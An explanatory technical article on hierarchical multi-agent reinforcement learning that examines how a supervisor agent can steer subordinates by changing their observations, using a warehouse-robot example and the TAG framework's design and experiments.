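# Steering Subordinate Agents Through Their Observations in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

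## What it means to steer a learner through what it observes

Observation steering is a way for one learning agent to influence another by changing only what the other observes. The influencing agent is called the supervisor, and the agent below it in the hierarchy is called the subordinate. The subordinate keeps its own policy, its own reward and its full set of actions. The method belongs to multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. *TAG* (Paolo, Benechehab and colleagues, 2025) uses it to control a whole hierarchy.

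### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, picks an action, and gets back a new observation together with a number, the reward. The rule that takes the agent from what it has observed to an action, or to probabilities over actions, is its policy, π. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes as

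V_π(s₀) = E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) | s₀ ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the action and R is the reward function. The expectation is over all trajectories that the policy and the environment can produce from the starting state s₀.

In the easiest problems, the observation shows the whole state. Most agents that move about in the world observe only part of the state, a condition called partial observability, and they do better if they remember. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the history of observations and actions. Partial observability also creates most of the opportunities to steer a subordinate through its observations. A subordinate that already sees the full state has nothing to learn from a supervisor about the environment,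 though it may still learn something about what the other agents will do.

A multi-agent task is cooperative when all agents receive the same reward. In the notation of *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), r(s, **a**, i) = r(s, **a**, j) for every pair of agents i and j, where **a** lists all agents' actions. In a mixed-motive task, the rewards overlap only in part. For example, two delivery robots both gain from a clear floor, but each gains a bit more if the other gives way. Even cooperative tasks are hard. According to Amato, the worst-case work of finding an optimal solution grows polynomially with problem size for one agent that sees the state, essentially exponentially for one agent with a partial view, and essentially doubly exponentially for a team whose members each have their own partial view. Nobody solves large problems of this last kind exactly, which is a large part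 of the reason for splitting them up in a hierarchy.

The experiments on such hierarchies use three training algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) improves a policy in cautious steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Success Induced Task Prioritization* (2023) describes its clipped objective as penalising the new policy for moving far from the old one. Independent PPO gives every agent its own PPO learner with only local inputs, so each agent treats the others as part of its environment. According to *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021), multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) differs from independent PPO only in that its value function may use global information. The value function is a network that estimates future reward and is used only during training. Each policy still acts on what its own agent observes.

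Simultaneous learning makes each agent's environment non-stationary. The same action in the same state can start to have different consequences because another agent has changed its policy. Paolo and colleagues point out that stored experience quickly becomes outdated under these conditions. In a hierarchy, this affects both levels. The supervisor estimates the value of its outputs from how its subordinates respond, and those responses change as the subordinates train. Kryzhanovskiy, Glazyrina and colleagues (2025) count this among the core challenges of hierarchical learning in *Reinforcement Networks*, a framework that builds on TAG. The subordinates receive inputs from a supervisor that is still learning what to send, so an input that accompanied one situation early in training may accompany another later.

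### Four ways to influence a subordinate

An invented example shows what a supervisor can influence. A warehouse robot stands at a junction with a box to deliver. It can drive through the next aisle, which takes 10 seconds, or go round by the outer corridor, which takes 20. On one trip in four, at random, a pallet blocks the aisle, and the robot has to back out and go round, which brings the total to 40 seconds. The robot loses one point of reward per second. It cannot see into the aisle, but the supervisor can, through an overhead camera.

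Left alone, the robot learns to drive into the aisle every time, because that takes 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 40 = 17.5 seconds on average, less than the 20 seconds the alternative takes. A robot that could see the pallet would average only 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 20 = 12.5 seconds.

The supervisor can *choose the action* by overriding the robot at the junction and turning it left or right. The average drops to 12.5 seconds at once, without any learning by the robot. But the supervisor now has to choose the robots' moves. With five possible moves per robot, there are 625 joint actions for four robots and almost ten million for ten. Amato identifies this exponential growth as the weakness of fully centralised control.

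The supervisor can *set a goal and attach a reward to it*. For example, it might name the far end of the outer corridor and reward the robot for getting there. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) gives the usual form of this reward, an indicator 𝕀(s = g) that is 1 when the state s equals the goal g and 0 otherwise. The robot works out how to drive there, but the supervisor has to know which place to name, and something in the system has to check whether the robot arrived.

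It can *change the reward* and name no target. Suppose the supervisor fines the robot for running into the pallet. Once the fine exceeds 10 points, the aisle costs more than the corridor on average, and the robot switches to the corridor for good. It now takes 20 seconds on every trip, which is worse than if the supervisor had done nothing. The fine changed what the robot gains and loses, but the robot still cannot tell a clear aisle from a blocked one, so it can only avoid both. (If the supervisor announced the fine at the junction, trip by trip, the robot could tell them apart. The announcement would then be doing the work of an observation.)

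The supervisor can instead *change the observation*. It adds a signal, σ, to the robot's sensor readings, which is 1 when the supervisor sees a pallet and 0 when it does not. The robot's reward and available moves stay the same. At the start of training, the robot has not learned what σ indicates. But trips into the aisle keep taking 40 seconds when σ = 1 and 10 seconds when σ = 0, so the policy learns to treat the two cases differently. The average falls to 12.5 seconds, as good as under direct control, although the supervisor never controls the robot's movements.

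The signal changes the robot's route only because it gives information about something that already affects the robot's own reward. Let p be the probability of a pallet given the signal. The aisle takes 10 + 30p seconds on average, so the corridor is the better choice only when p is above one third. If the supervisor sends σ = 1 at random, p stays at one quarter, and a robot that has learned this still takes the aisle.

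*Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) borrows a distinction from computational economics between influencing others with tangible goods (mechanism design) and influencing them with information (information design). *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2021) likens reward engineering to mechanism design, since both change the game itself and therefore the agents' preferences over actions. Steering a learner through its observations is a form of information design and shares the weakness that Lin and colleagues stress. The receiver can ignore information, so the sender has to provide something the receiver is willing to respect.

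### From feudal managers to TAG

Hierarchies of learners are much older than TAG, and the early ones used goals. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1992) built a chain of managers and sub-managers modeled on a fiefdom. Each manager has absolute power over the level below, setting its tasks, rewards and punishments. Under the paper's "reward hiding" rule, a sub-manager earns its reward for doing what its manager ordered, even if the order was a mistake, and earns nothing for serving the larger goal in some other way. A second rule, "information hiding", prevents each level from seeing tasks and choices more than one step away.

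Dayan and Hinton tested the system in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, which they repeatedly divided into quarters, with managers for the separate parts at each level. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west at its own scale, or order a search inside the current region. The feudal system started out slower than ordinary Q-learning (a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state) because it wasted many moves on orders that could not work. Later it found the goal much faster, and it showed a similar pattern after they moved the goal. Dayan and Hinton advised caution in reading the curves because they had made little effort to tune the learning parameters.

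In the 1992 system, the sub-manager received the manager's command as part of the state on which it based its choices, so the command was an extra input, much like σ in the warehouse. The sub-manager did not need to understand the command beforehand. After learning, the command's meaning consisted in how it changed the sub-manager's choices. A learned response to an input from above is therefore not new in TAG, but TAG leaves out the reward for compliance.

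Recent feudal designs still steer subordinates partly through reward. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) describes Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies, a 2019 design in which one manager sends sub-goals to many workers, who earn reward by reaching them. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties a sub-manager's reward to how well the manager above it did by assigning its goal.

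TAG took its inspiration from biology instead. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, the biologist Levin (2022) proposed a framework, TAME, that treats organisms as nested agents, with cells within tissues and tissues within organs. Levin writes that each higher-level self "deforms the option space" for the selves below it, so the lower levels serve the larger aim by following their own local gradients, without understanding that aim. For example, when a budding organ is in the wrong place, it may give off a stress signal. The surrounding cells receive no plan of the body, but they make way because moving reduces the stress that reaches them.

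Levin also ranks systems on an axis of persuadability, by the kind of intervention that works best on them. A clock responds only to rewiring, a thermostat to a new setpoint, an animal to signals and training, and a person to an argument. The further along the axis a system lies, the less an engineer has to know about its internal workings to change its behavior. For example, a trainer can teach a pigeon to distinguish films of dancing from films of martial arts without directly manipulating its neurons.

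Paolo and colleagues take from TAME the idea that changes in local conditions can coordinate many parts without central control. This reading is fair but narrower than Levin's original, in which higher levels also direct their parts through constraints and rewards. The stress signal in his example is unpleasant to the cells that receive it, so it works as a punishment at least as much as a piece of information. *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* states that the higher level shapes the lower one "via rewards and other actions". In biology, as these works describe it, higher levels use several of the warehouse levers at once. This makes control without micromanagement more plausible, but it leaves open whether the observation lever is enough on its own.

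### What TAG claims

In TAG, the policy of a lower-level agent takes the output of a higher-level agent as an input, alongside its own observation. In the warehouse notation, the subordinate's action is a = π(σ, o), where σ is the higher-level output and o is the subordinate's ordinary observation. Paolo and colleagues write that the higher level's actions do not directly control the lower agents but "modify their observation space, subtly influencing their behavior while preserving their autonomy". They add that higher levels can "guide lower levels toward desired behaviors without needing to specify exact goals".

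The part about goals is literally true, since nobody has to write down a target state for the subordinate or test whether it got there. But "desired behaviors" still presupposes a standard. In a trained hierarchy, that standard is the supervisor's own reward, which determines the signals the supervisor learns to send. Someone therefore still has to specify what the system is for, but in the supervisor's reward rather than in goals for the subordinate.

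Autonomy is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't define it. In places it means that each level can have its own learning algorithm and internals, which TAG provides by construction. The stronger reading is that the subordinate remains free to act on its own reward whatever the supervisor sends. This also holds if the supervisor changes only the observation, but that freedom also lets the subordinate disregard the signal. The terminology isn't settled either. Kryzhanovskiy and colleagues, who keep this kind of input in their extension of TAG, call it an instruction. A policy that receives σ as one input among others is the same mathematical object under either name, and a builder can't tell from either name how much σ will affect the policy's actions.

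The word "subtly" doesn't specify how strongly a signal influences the subordinate, and that strength can vary widely. In the warehouse example, one added number completely reversed the robot's choice when the number tracked the pallet, but had no effect when the supervisor sent it at random. A builder needs to measure the subordinate's responsiveness, which is how much its action probabilities change when the signal changes and everything else stays fixed.

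It is also an open question how strongly the signal σ influences a subordinate that has its own reward, and what, if anything, the supervisor can guarantee about the resulting behaviour. A supervisor that chooses the subordinate's action directly has that guarantee already. Some theory exists for goals with rewards. AIhub's *Theoretical remarks on feudal hierarchies and reinforcement learning* (2024) reports a proof that Q-learning in a feudal hierarchy converges with probability 1 to the correct solution at every level. Paolo and colleagues list convergence guarantees for deep hierarchies as future work. Even a proof of convergence would show only that learning settles, and it might settle on a subordinate that ignores σ.

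## Choosing what the supervisor may change

A supervisor that leaves rewards and actions alone can still change an observation in several ways. It can add a signal, as the warehouse supervisor did. It can also reveal or withhold true facts, or alter readings the subordinate already relies on. The choice affects how soon the steering works, how much it can change the subordinate's behavior, and whether the subordinate's further learning can undo that change.

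### Adding, revealing and altering

An added signal works only after the subordinate has learned what it correlates with, as in the warehouse, so the builder has to give the policy a spare input before training starts. But the supervisor needs no knowledge of the subordinate's internals, and the signal can come to represent things no sensor measures, such as a plan for the whole warehouse. The subordinate still receives all its original readings, so it can learn to act as it would have without a supervisor.

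Revealing a fact can work faster. Suppose the supervisor sends the robot the overhead picture of the aisle on only some trips. A robot that can already interpret such pictures benefits at once. For this to work, the supervisor must control a source of information that the robot can't replace with its own sensors, and the fact must matter to the robot's decision.

Choosing when to show or hide a true picture gives the supervisor only limited control. No pattern of showing and hiding can send a robot that understands the pattern down the corridor every time. The robot's estimate of the chance of a pallet must average one quarter over all trips, below the one third at which it would switch to the corridor. If the supervisor cuts the feed only when there is a pallet, a robot that keeps learning will also soon treat a blank screen as a sign of a pallet.

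Altering a reading requires write access to the subordinate's sensor data but no new learning, because the policy responds to a false reading as it would to a true one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route from a satellite position. If the position is wrong, the car plans a route that would suit the false position, and may hit a wall. The altered reading replaces the true one, so the subordinate has no clean copy to use instead. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) uses the video game Pong to distinguish altering an observation from adding a message to it. Altering the picture can hide the ball, and then no policy can play well, whereas an appended message can't hide anything.

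### Telling a signal from a goal

In code, a signal and a goal look the same. According to Ray's *Hierarchical Environments*, a documentation page for the RLlib training library, the environment class is responsible for passing goals downward "as part of the lower-level agent observation". The environment also has to supply the rewards at every level, and only a goal affects the subordinate's reward. A builder can check which kind a message is by holding the state and the subordinate's action fixed, swapping the message, and recomputing the subordinate's reward. The message works at least partly as a goal if the reward changes, and is only a signal if the reward is the same for every message.

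By this check, TAG sends signals to its lowest level, where rewards come directly from the environment. Paolo and colleagues name Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies, the 2019 manager-and-workers design, as the closest earlier work. But they compared TAG only with MAPPO, independent PPO and a single PPO learner that controls all the agents, none of which sets goals. Their experiments therefore do not show whether signals can replace goals.

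The 2019 design itself offers better evidence. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, used a task with a speaker and one or more listeners. Each listener has to reach a landmark of a particular colour. It can see the landmarks but doesn't know which one is its target. The speaker knows the target's colour but can only send messages. In the feudal version, the speaker is the manager. Its message names a landmark, and the listener's reward is the negative of its distance from that landmark, even if it is the wrong one. The speaker's reward depends on the listener's distance from the true target.

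The two comparison methods, DDPG and MADDPG, rewarded both speaker and listener for closeness to the true target. The listener's reward was not calculated from the message, so the message was only a signal. DDPG trains each agent only from its own experience, while MADDPG adds value estimates that use every agent's observations and actions during training. The feudal agents also used DDPG. The results below are mean rewards per episode over the last 1,000 of 100,000 training episodes, adjusted for the number of listeners. Values nearer zero are better. The last column is the score of a listener that heads for the middle of the landmarks.

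| Listeners | Landmarks | Goals (feudal) | Signals (MADDPG) | Signals (DDPG) | Middle of the landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −6.63 | −6.58 | −14.26 | −17.28 |
| 1 | 6 | −6.91 | −6.69 | −18.10 | −18.95 |
| 1 | 12 | −7.79 | −15.96 | −19.32 | −19.56 |
| 3 | 6 | −7.10 | −11.13 | −18.90 | −18.95 |
| 5 | 6 | −7.17 | −18.47 | −19.73 | −18.95 |
| 10 | 6 | −8.96 | −19.80 | −21.19 | −18.95 |

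With one listener and up to six landmarks, signals did as well as goals, provided that training was centralised. With twelve landmarks or several listeners, signals did worse than goals, and in the largest cases the listeners did no better than if they had gone to the middle. This suggests that the listeners got almost no information from the messages, although the messages could have contained exactly what they needed.

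Besides changing the reward, Ahilan and Dayan trained the workers for 10,000 episodes before the manager began to learn, and made the manager repeat each message for 8 of an episode's 25 steps. The feudal system kept its lead over MADDPG without the early training, but without the repetition it did only about as well as MADDPG on the twelve-landmark task. Repetition didn't help MADDPG. So the advantage seems to come from a goal that lasts long enough for the worker to pursue it. It also depends on the designer supplying a suitable set of goals and a formula that turns each one into a reward.

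In a harder task, three workers had to cover the three targets among six landmarks while avoiding collisions. The feudal team covered more than twice as many targets as the MADDPG team, which collided over four times as often. The collision penalty applied only to the workers, so even here the manager didn't control their whole reward.

A small game from the same paper shows why a goal influences a player more than a message alone. Two players each choose A or B. Both earn 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. Either split works, but neither player knows which one the other expects. Suppose player X can set player Y's reward by sending the goal "A", so that Y earns 1 for A and 0 for B whatever X does. Y then chooses A, and X can safely choose B. If X sends the same message without changing the reward, Y gains from choosing A only if X then chooses B. If Y has learned that X's messages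 are unrelated to X's moves, it has no reason to act on them.

*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes a middle position. Its managers send learned vectors, which become part of the workers' observations. The paper calls these vectors goals, but like TAG's signals, they have no specified meaning, and nobody checks whether a worker has reached one. A worker's reward, however, is the manager's advantage for the goal the manager sent, divided by the number of steps the goal lasted. The advantage measures how much better things went after that goal than the manager's value function had predicted. Workers receive no reward directly from the environment. The paper proves that this arrangement serves the overall task, assuming that each level learns while the others stay fixed, that future rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, and that goals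 don't last too long.

One of its experiments comes close to comparing the two kinds of message directly. Robots had to explore a grid in which some cells were worth more than others. In one variant, the goals stayed in the observations, but sub-managers and workers earned only environment rewards. Over six runs per configuration, the full scheme did no worse than this variant and learned from fewer samples, so rewarding the response to the message mainly made learning faster here. This is more encouraging for signals than the speaker and listener experiments, but the robots also exchanged messages with their neighbours, so they didn't depend on the managers alone.

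A builder can also let the higher level's guidance enter both the subordinate's observation and its reward, as in *CHMAS* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Four agents collect resources on a 25-by-25 grid. Only the higher level sees which squares the team has visited, and it assigns each agent a 9-by-9 region. An agent earns reward for what it collects, loses 0.01 per step, and loses another 0.01 for every step outside its region. Over 400 training episodes, the agents' returns rose from about −80 to −10, and the trained agents spread out over the grid. Wang and colleagues report no version in which the guidance entered only the observation, so their results can't separate the effect of knowing the region from the effect of the penalty for leaving it.

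### What a fixed policy can and cannot do

Ray's sample configuration trains only the top-level policy and leaves the lower one frozen. In this arrangement the supervisor's reach has an exact limit. Let φ(σ|s) be the supervisor's signalling scheme, the probability that it sends signal σ in state s, and let o be what the subordinate observes there. The subordinate then takes action a with probability

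P(a|s) = Σ_σ φ(σ|s) π(a|o,σ)

This is a weighted average of behaviors that the policy already contains, and the supervisor chooses only the weights. Suppose the robot takes the corridor with probability 0.9 when σ = 1 and 0.2 when σ = 0. The supervisor can obtain any probability from 0.2 to 0.9, but none outside that range. If the probability is 0.2 under both signals, the supervisor cannot change it. More signals help only if the policy responds to them differently. Over many steps, the supervisor can still combine these behaviors into journeys that the robot never made in training, but at each step it can only mix behaviors the policy already contains.

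A supervisor that may alter readings can also trigger anything the policy would do under any reading the supervisor can fake. Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020) found in *CopyCAT* that altered observations could consistently make trained Atari agents follow a policy chosen by an outsider, even though the outsider couldn't change the agents' internal state. A trained policy may therefore contain many behaviors that its builder never meant anyone to trigger, and a supervisor that can alter the policy's readings can trigger some of them.

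A subordinate that goes on learning imposes a different limit. Let Q(o,σ,a) be the return it can expect after action a, where o includes whatever it remembers. Suppose that once the subordinate knows o, the signal does not help to predict anything that comes later, whichever action it takes. Then

Q(o,σ,a) = Q(o,a) for every σ

and the best action is the same under every signal. To keep its effect, a signal has to improve the subordinate's predictions about the environment or about other agents, such as a second robot that is about to enter the aisle. The only exception is a tie. If the aisle and the corridor were exactly equal in cost, the robot could follow an empty signal and lose nothing.

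This limit applies to false signals too. Suppose the robot has learned from honest signals, and the supervisor then starts sending σ = 1 on every trip to keep the aisle free. A frozen robot goes round every time and averages 20 seconds instead of 12.5. A robot that is still learning can discover that σ = 1 now comes with a pallet only one time in four, and that the aisle again takes 17.5 seconds on average, but only if it sometimes tries the aisle despite the signal. If it has stopped exploring, it could keep going round indefinitely. Once the robot discovers the change, the supervisor also can't steer it with honest signals until it relearns them.

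Lu and colleagues prove a version of the limit for the extreme case where the learner sees the whole state and each message depends only on that state. The messages then add no information and don't affect the rewards or what happens next. A learner with a separate table entry for every combination of state and message learns the same policy whatever the messages are, as long as it starts out treating them all alike. A learner guaranteed to reach an optimal policy in ordinary problems still reaches one, with the same expected return.

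This is less true of neural networks, because what they learn from one input changes their response to others. In Lu and colleagues' experiments on simple control tasks and a small video game, uninformative messages could raise or lower a network's rewards during training and influence its behavior afterwards. So a builder can't assume that uninformative messages are harmless. A supervisor also shouldn't rely on these effects to steer, since they come from imperfect learning and might not occur in a better learner.

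### What a changed observation can cost

Zhang and colleagues study what happens to a fixed policy when somebody else chooses its readings. In their model, the true state is s, but the agent sees a different state ν(s) from a permitted set B(s) and acts on that. The environment still moves on from s. Without the restriction to B(s), the problem could become trivial, because the adversary could show the agent anything at all. Their main bound is

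max_s [ V_π(s) − V_π∘ν(s) ] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|ŝ) )

α = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1−γ)² ] · max |R|

The left side is the largest drop in the agent's own expected reward that any permitted ν can cause from any starting state. The total variation distance, D_TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of actions. For the robot that takes the corridor with probability 0.9 or 0.2, this distance is 0.7. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count.

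The bound also applies to an added signal σ if the policy reads σ as part of the state and B(s) contains the readings in s paired with every possible σ. The distance on the right-hand side is then the subordinate's responsiveness, and the bound limits how much wrong signals can reduce its performance.

In practice the bound is loose. With γ = 0.9, α is 182 times the largest reward, but the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20 times the largest reward, because rewards lie between −max |R| and max |R| and the discount weights add up to 10. The bound therefore gives new information only when responsiveness is below about 0.11. With γ = 0.99, this threshold drops to about 0.01. Responsiveness to a signal that reliably turns a robot left or right is far above both thresholds, so the bound gives no useful guarantee to someone designing such a signal.

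Where the bound applies, it also limits the supervisor's influence. If no signal can shift the subordinate's policy much, then no signal can change the supervisor's return much either, by an argument of the same form with the supervisor's reward in place of the subordinate's. Protecting a subordinate from bad signals in this way therefore makes it harder to steer with good ones. Zhang and colleagues use their bound to justify a training penalty on policies that shift under small changes of observation, and the penalty made agents much more robust against strong attacks. In a steered hierarchy, a builder might apply the penalty to the ordinary sensors but should exclude σ, or training will remove the responsiveness that steering depends on.

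The model has other limits. It assumes that ν depends only on the current state and never changes, whereas a supervisor in training keeps changing its scheme. It also assumes that the policy would see the whole state without interference. Zhang and colleagues prove that under the strongest adversary an optimal policy doesn't always exist, because protecting the agent in one state can mean giving up reward in another. In their three-state example, the normally optimal policy earns nothing under attack, while a policy that acts at random still earns something because its actions don't depend on the false readings.

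Later work has extended the model. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) finds that optimal policies and robust equilibria can also fail to exist with several agents. It proposes maximising average performance under the worst alterations instead, and proves that a policy that does this exists when states and actions are finite. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) permits only alterations that leave the optimal action unchanged. This makes the defender's problem easier, but it rules out most of the alterations a supervisor would want to make, since their purpose is to change the action. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) bases its own bounds on the same total variation distance, so responsiveness remains the central quantity.

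Two papers come closer to practical tools. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) takes a policy for an agent that sees only part of the state, sets a largest acceptable loss, and looks for the largest change in the observations that keeps the loss within that limit. A designer could use this figure to decide how much a supervisor may alter the observations. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes methods that compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on a policy network's outputs for all inputs within a given range. If that range covers every value of σ, the limits enclose every output the supervisor can make a fixed policy produce.

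### Three meanings of autonomy

Whether observation steering preserves a subordinate's autonomy depends on what the subordinate has to keep.

Autonomy might mean that the subordinate keeps its own policy. Every method in this section preserves autonomy in this sense, including those that assign goals. However, the Atari agents that Hussenot and colleagues led astray also kept their policies, and the attack controlled them through those policies. This definition is therefore of little use to a builder, since an agent can meet it while being completely controlled.

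A subordinate might have to keep its own reward function. This requirement would separate goal-setting from the other methods, since only goals change the reward function. Wang and colleagues' agents keep part of their original reward, while the workers in the message-passing hierarchy never receive the environment's reward. But a subordinate can keep its reward function and still lose reward, as the misled robot does when it spends 20 seconds on every trip.

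In the most demanding sense, autonomy means that the subordinate can ignore the supervisor. A subordinate that is still learning can learn to ignore an added signal, because its original readings remain intact. It can also learn to ignore a fact that the supervisor reveals, but it can't recover one that the supervisor withholds. If the supervisor alters a reading, the subordinate can protect itself only by giving up that sensor or checking it against another. A frozen policy can't learn to ignore anything, so if it already responds to σ, it will respond just as readily to a false σ. In this sense, TAG preserves autonomy only while its subordinates keep learning, and perhaps not fully even then, since neural networks can react to empty messages. A builder who wants reliable steering may prefer to freeze the subordinate, but doing so removes the autonomy that the framework is meant to preserve.

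### When an action must never happen

Suppose people sometimes work in the aisle, and the robot must never drive in while someone is there. The robot could learn to turn away when the supervisor sends a signal for "person in the aisle", but it could still sometimes enter, because policies that choose among a fixed set of actions, as the robot's does at the junction, usually give every action a probability above zero. If the robot still enters with probability 0.001 at each decision, the chance of it entering at least once in 1,000 such decisions is 63 percent. The supervisor cannot reduce the probability at each decision below the lowest value the policy gives for entering under any signal, and that value can change if the robot keeps learning.

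A penalty doesn't solve the problem either. In Wang and colleagues' task, the penalty for a step outside the assigned region is 0.01, the same as the time penalty for any step. An agent that sees a valuable resource just outside the region therefore has a strong incentive to collect it. A larger penalty makes this rarer, but the agent still weighs the penalty against what it can gain, and it may have to break the rule several times to learn how large the penalty is.

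A rule without exceptions calls for a restriction on the actions themselves. The usual method is shielding. A separate program sits between the policy and the motors, checks each action against the current state, and blocks those that would break the rule. If safe(s) is the set of permitted actions in state s, the robot takes an action a from that set with probability

π(a|o,σ) / Σ_{b ∈ safe(s)} π(b|o,σ)

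and takes any other action with probability zero, whatever the supervisor sends and whatever the subordinate has learned. If the policy gives no probability to any permitted action, the shield needs a default, such as stopping. The supervisor can go on steering among the actions that remain.

A shield removes some of the subordinate's actions, so this is no longer observation steering. It also requires knowledge that steering doesn't, starting with a precisely written rule. The shield has to predict where the robot's actions will lead, because a robot that approaches the aisle too fast may reach a point where no permitted action can stop it in time. The shield therefore has to limit the robot's speed well before that point. The guarantee also depends on accurate information about the state. If the overhead camera misses the person, the shield will let the robot through.

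## Building the hierarchy

Someone building a hierarchy for a warehouse with dozens of robots and several layers of supervisors has to decide which agents send signals to which, how often, and what they get back. TAG handles this with a software interface called LevelEnv, which makes each level of the hierarchy the environment for the level above.

### A level as an environment

In a reinforcement learning program, reset() normally starts an episode, and step() carries out an action and returns the next observation and reward. LevelEnv wraps a level of agents in the same two functions, following the conventions of PettingZoo, a standard library of multi-agent environments. An agent on the next level up calls step() with its signals and gets observations and rewards back, as it would from a simulator. The interface doesn't depend on how many levels lie below, so a builder can add a level or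 swap a PPO agent for a Q-learning one without rewriting the rest.

Let level 0 be the real environment and level 1 the workers that act in it. Paolo and colleagues give agent i on level l a policy

aᵢˡ = πᵢˡ( aᵢˡ⁺¹, oᵢˡ⁻¹ )

Here aᵢˡ⁺¹ is the part of the upper level's action addressed to this agent, in other words the signal σ, and oᵢˡ⁻¹ collects the messages from the agents below it. The output aᵢˡ is a set of signals for the agent's own subordinates or, for a worker, a move in the real environment. Each agent also has a communication function, which produces a message m and a reward r for the level above:

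(mᵢˡ, rᵢˡ) = φᵢˡ( oᵢˡ⁻¹, rᵢˡ⁻¹ )

(This φ is the paper's own symbol and has no connection with the signalling scheme φ(σ|s).)

The communication function does not take the signal from above as an input. A middle supervisor's reward therefore depends on how its workers fared, and would not change if the top agent's signal changed while everything below stayed fixed. By the test that separates signals from goals, TAG sends signals rather than goals at every level, including those where supervisors steer other supervisors.

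### One call of step()

The mechanism fits into 13 lines of pseudocode. Suppose the top agent calls step() on a level of middle supervisors during training.

1. Line 1 takes in the top agent's action, which contains one signal for each middle supervisor.
2. Line 2 runs each supervisor's policy on its signal and on the messages that last came up from its workers. The outputs are signals for the workers.
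3. Line 3 calls step() on the workers' level with those signals. The workers choose their moves by the same procedure and call step() on the real environment. New observations and rewards come back up.
4. Line 4 runs each supervisor's communication function on what came back, which gives a message and a reward for the top agent.
5. Lines 5 to 10 store the signal, observation, action and reward in each supervisor's memory and call its update function.
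6. Lines 11 to 13 join the supervisors' messages into one list and their rewards into another, and return both to the top agent.

Because of the nested call in line 3, the workers store and learn from a step before the supervisors do, and the supervisors before the top agent. The policies don't change at every step, though, because a PPO agent updates its policy only after filling a buffer, which holds 2,048 steps in these experiments.

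Implemented as written, the pseudocode pairs each action with the observation that followed it, but the learner needs the observation on which it based the action. Line 3 overwrites the old observation with the new one, and line 7 then stores the new one. An implementation has to save the old observation before it makes the nested call.

### Four workers, two supervisors and a top agent

Paolo and colleagues tested a three-level system in which a top agent supervises two middle agents, each middle agent supervises two workers, and each of the four workers controls one body in the environment. In the version called 3PPO, all seven agents are PPO learners and the signals are discrete. The paper gives the range of a signal as 0 to 5 in one place, which would make six values, and as five values in another, but the sizes in its appendix are consistent with five.

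PPO as used here picks one item from a single list, so a supervisor of several agents needs a list of every combination of signals. With five possible values per signal, a supervisor of two agents has 5 × 5 = 25 outputs, and a supervisor of four has 5⁴ = 625. The two-level system, 2PPO, puts one supervisor over all four workers, so that supervisor has 625 outputs. In 3PPO, each middle supervisor has 25 outputs. The top agent has 25 in one of the two test tasks and 625 in the other. It would have 625 if it sent each of the two middle supervisors a signal with 25 possible values, but the paper doesn't explain why the tasks differ.

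The upward messages are simpler because, except in one variant, the communication function only joins the observations from below and adds up the rewards. In the first task, a worker takes in 25 numbers, 24 from the environment and one from its supervisor, and the supervisor in 2PPO observes all 4 × 24 = 96 environment numbers. Joining observations makes them longer but no more abstract, although the paper describes higher levels as working with increasingly abstract representations. The appendix lists only 32 inputs for 3PPO's top agent in this task, where joining would give 96, so it would be worth checking the sizes against the code when reproducing the system.

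The levels run at different speeds. A middle supervisor sends new signals every second worker step, and the top agent does so every second supervisor step. Over a 100-step episode, this gives the following pattern.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Decisions in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top agent | new signals | same | same | same | new signals | 25 |
| Middle supervisors | new signals | same | new signals | same | new signals | 50 |
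| Workers | move | move | move | move | move | 100 |

If a pallet falls just after the top agent has chosen its signals at step 1, the top agent can't adjust them until step 5. The middle supervisors can respond at step 3, and a worker that sees the pallet can respond at step 2.

### What TAG's experiments found

Paolo and colleagues used two standard tasks with four agents and episodes of 100 steps. In Simple Spread, from the Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE), the agents move in a plane and must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Balance, from the VMAS simulator, they work together to hold up a line with a package on it and carry it to a goal. Every system trained for 2 million steps, and the curves are averages over five random seeds.

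For Simple Spread, Paolo and colleagues also wrote a rule by hand that assigns each agent a landmark and sends it there by the shortest path. Only the two three-level systems, 3PPO and 2MAPPO-PPO, matched this rule's average score over ten episodes. In 2MAPPO-PPO, the upper two levels use MAPPO learners and send each subordinate two continuous numbers instead of one of five options. MAPPO and independent PPO eventually did about as well as the two-level systems but needed more training, and a single PPO learner controlling all four agents performed poorly in both tasks.

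That last result probably occurs because the workers in 2PPO have their own policies, which can learn something useful even while the supervisor is still sending noise. The number of options alone doesn't explain it, because in Simple Spread the single learner has exactly as many joint moves to choose from as the 2PPO supervisor has joint signals.

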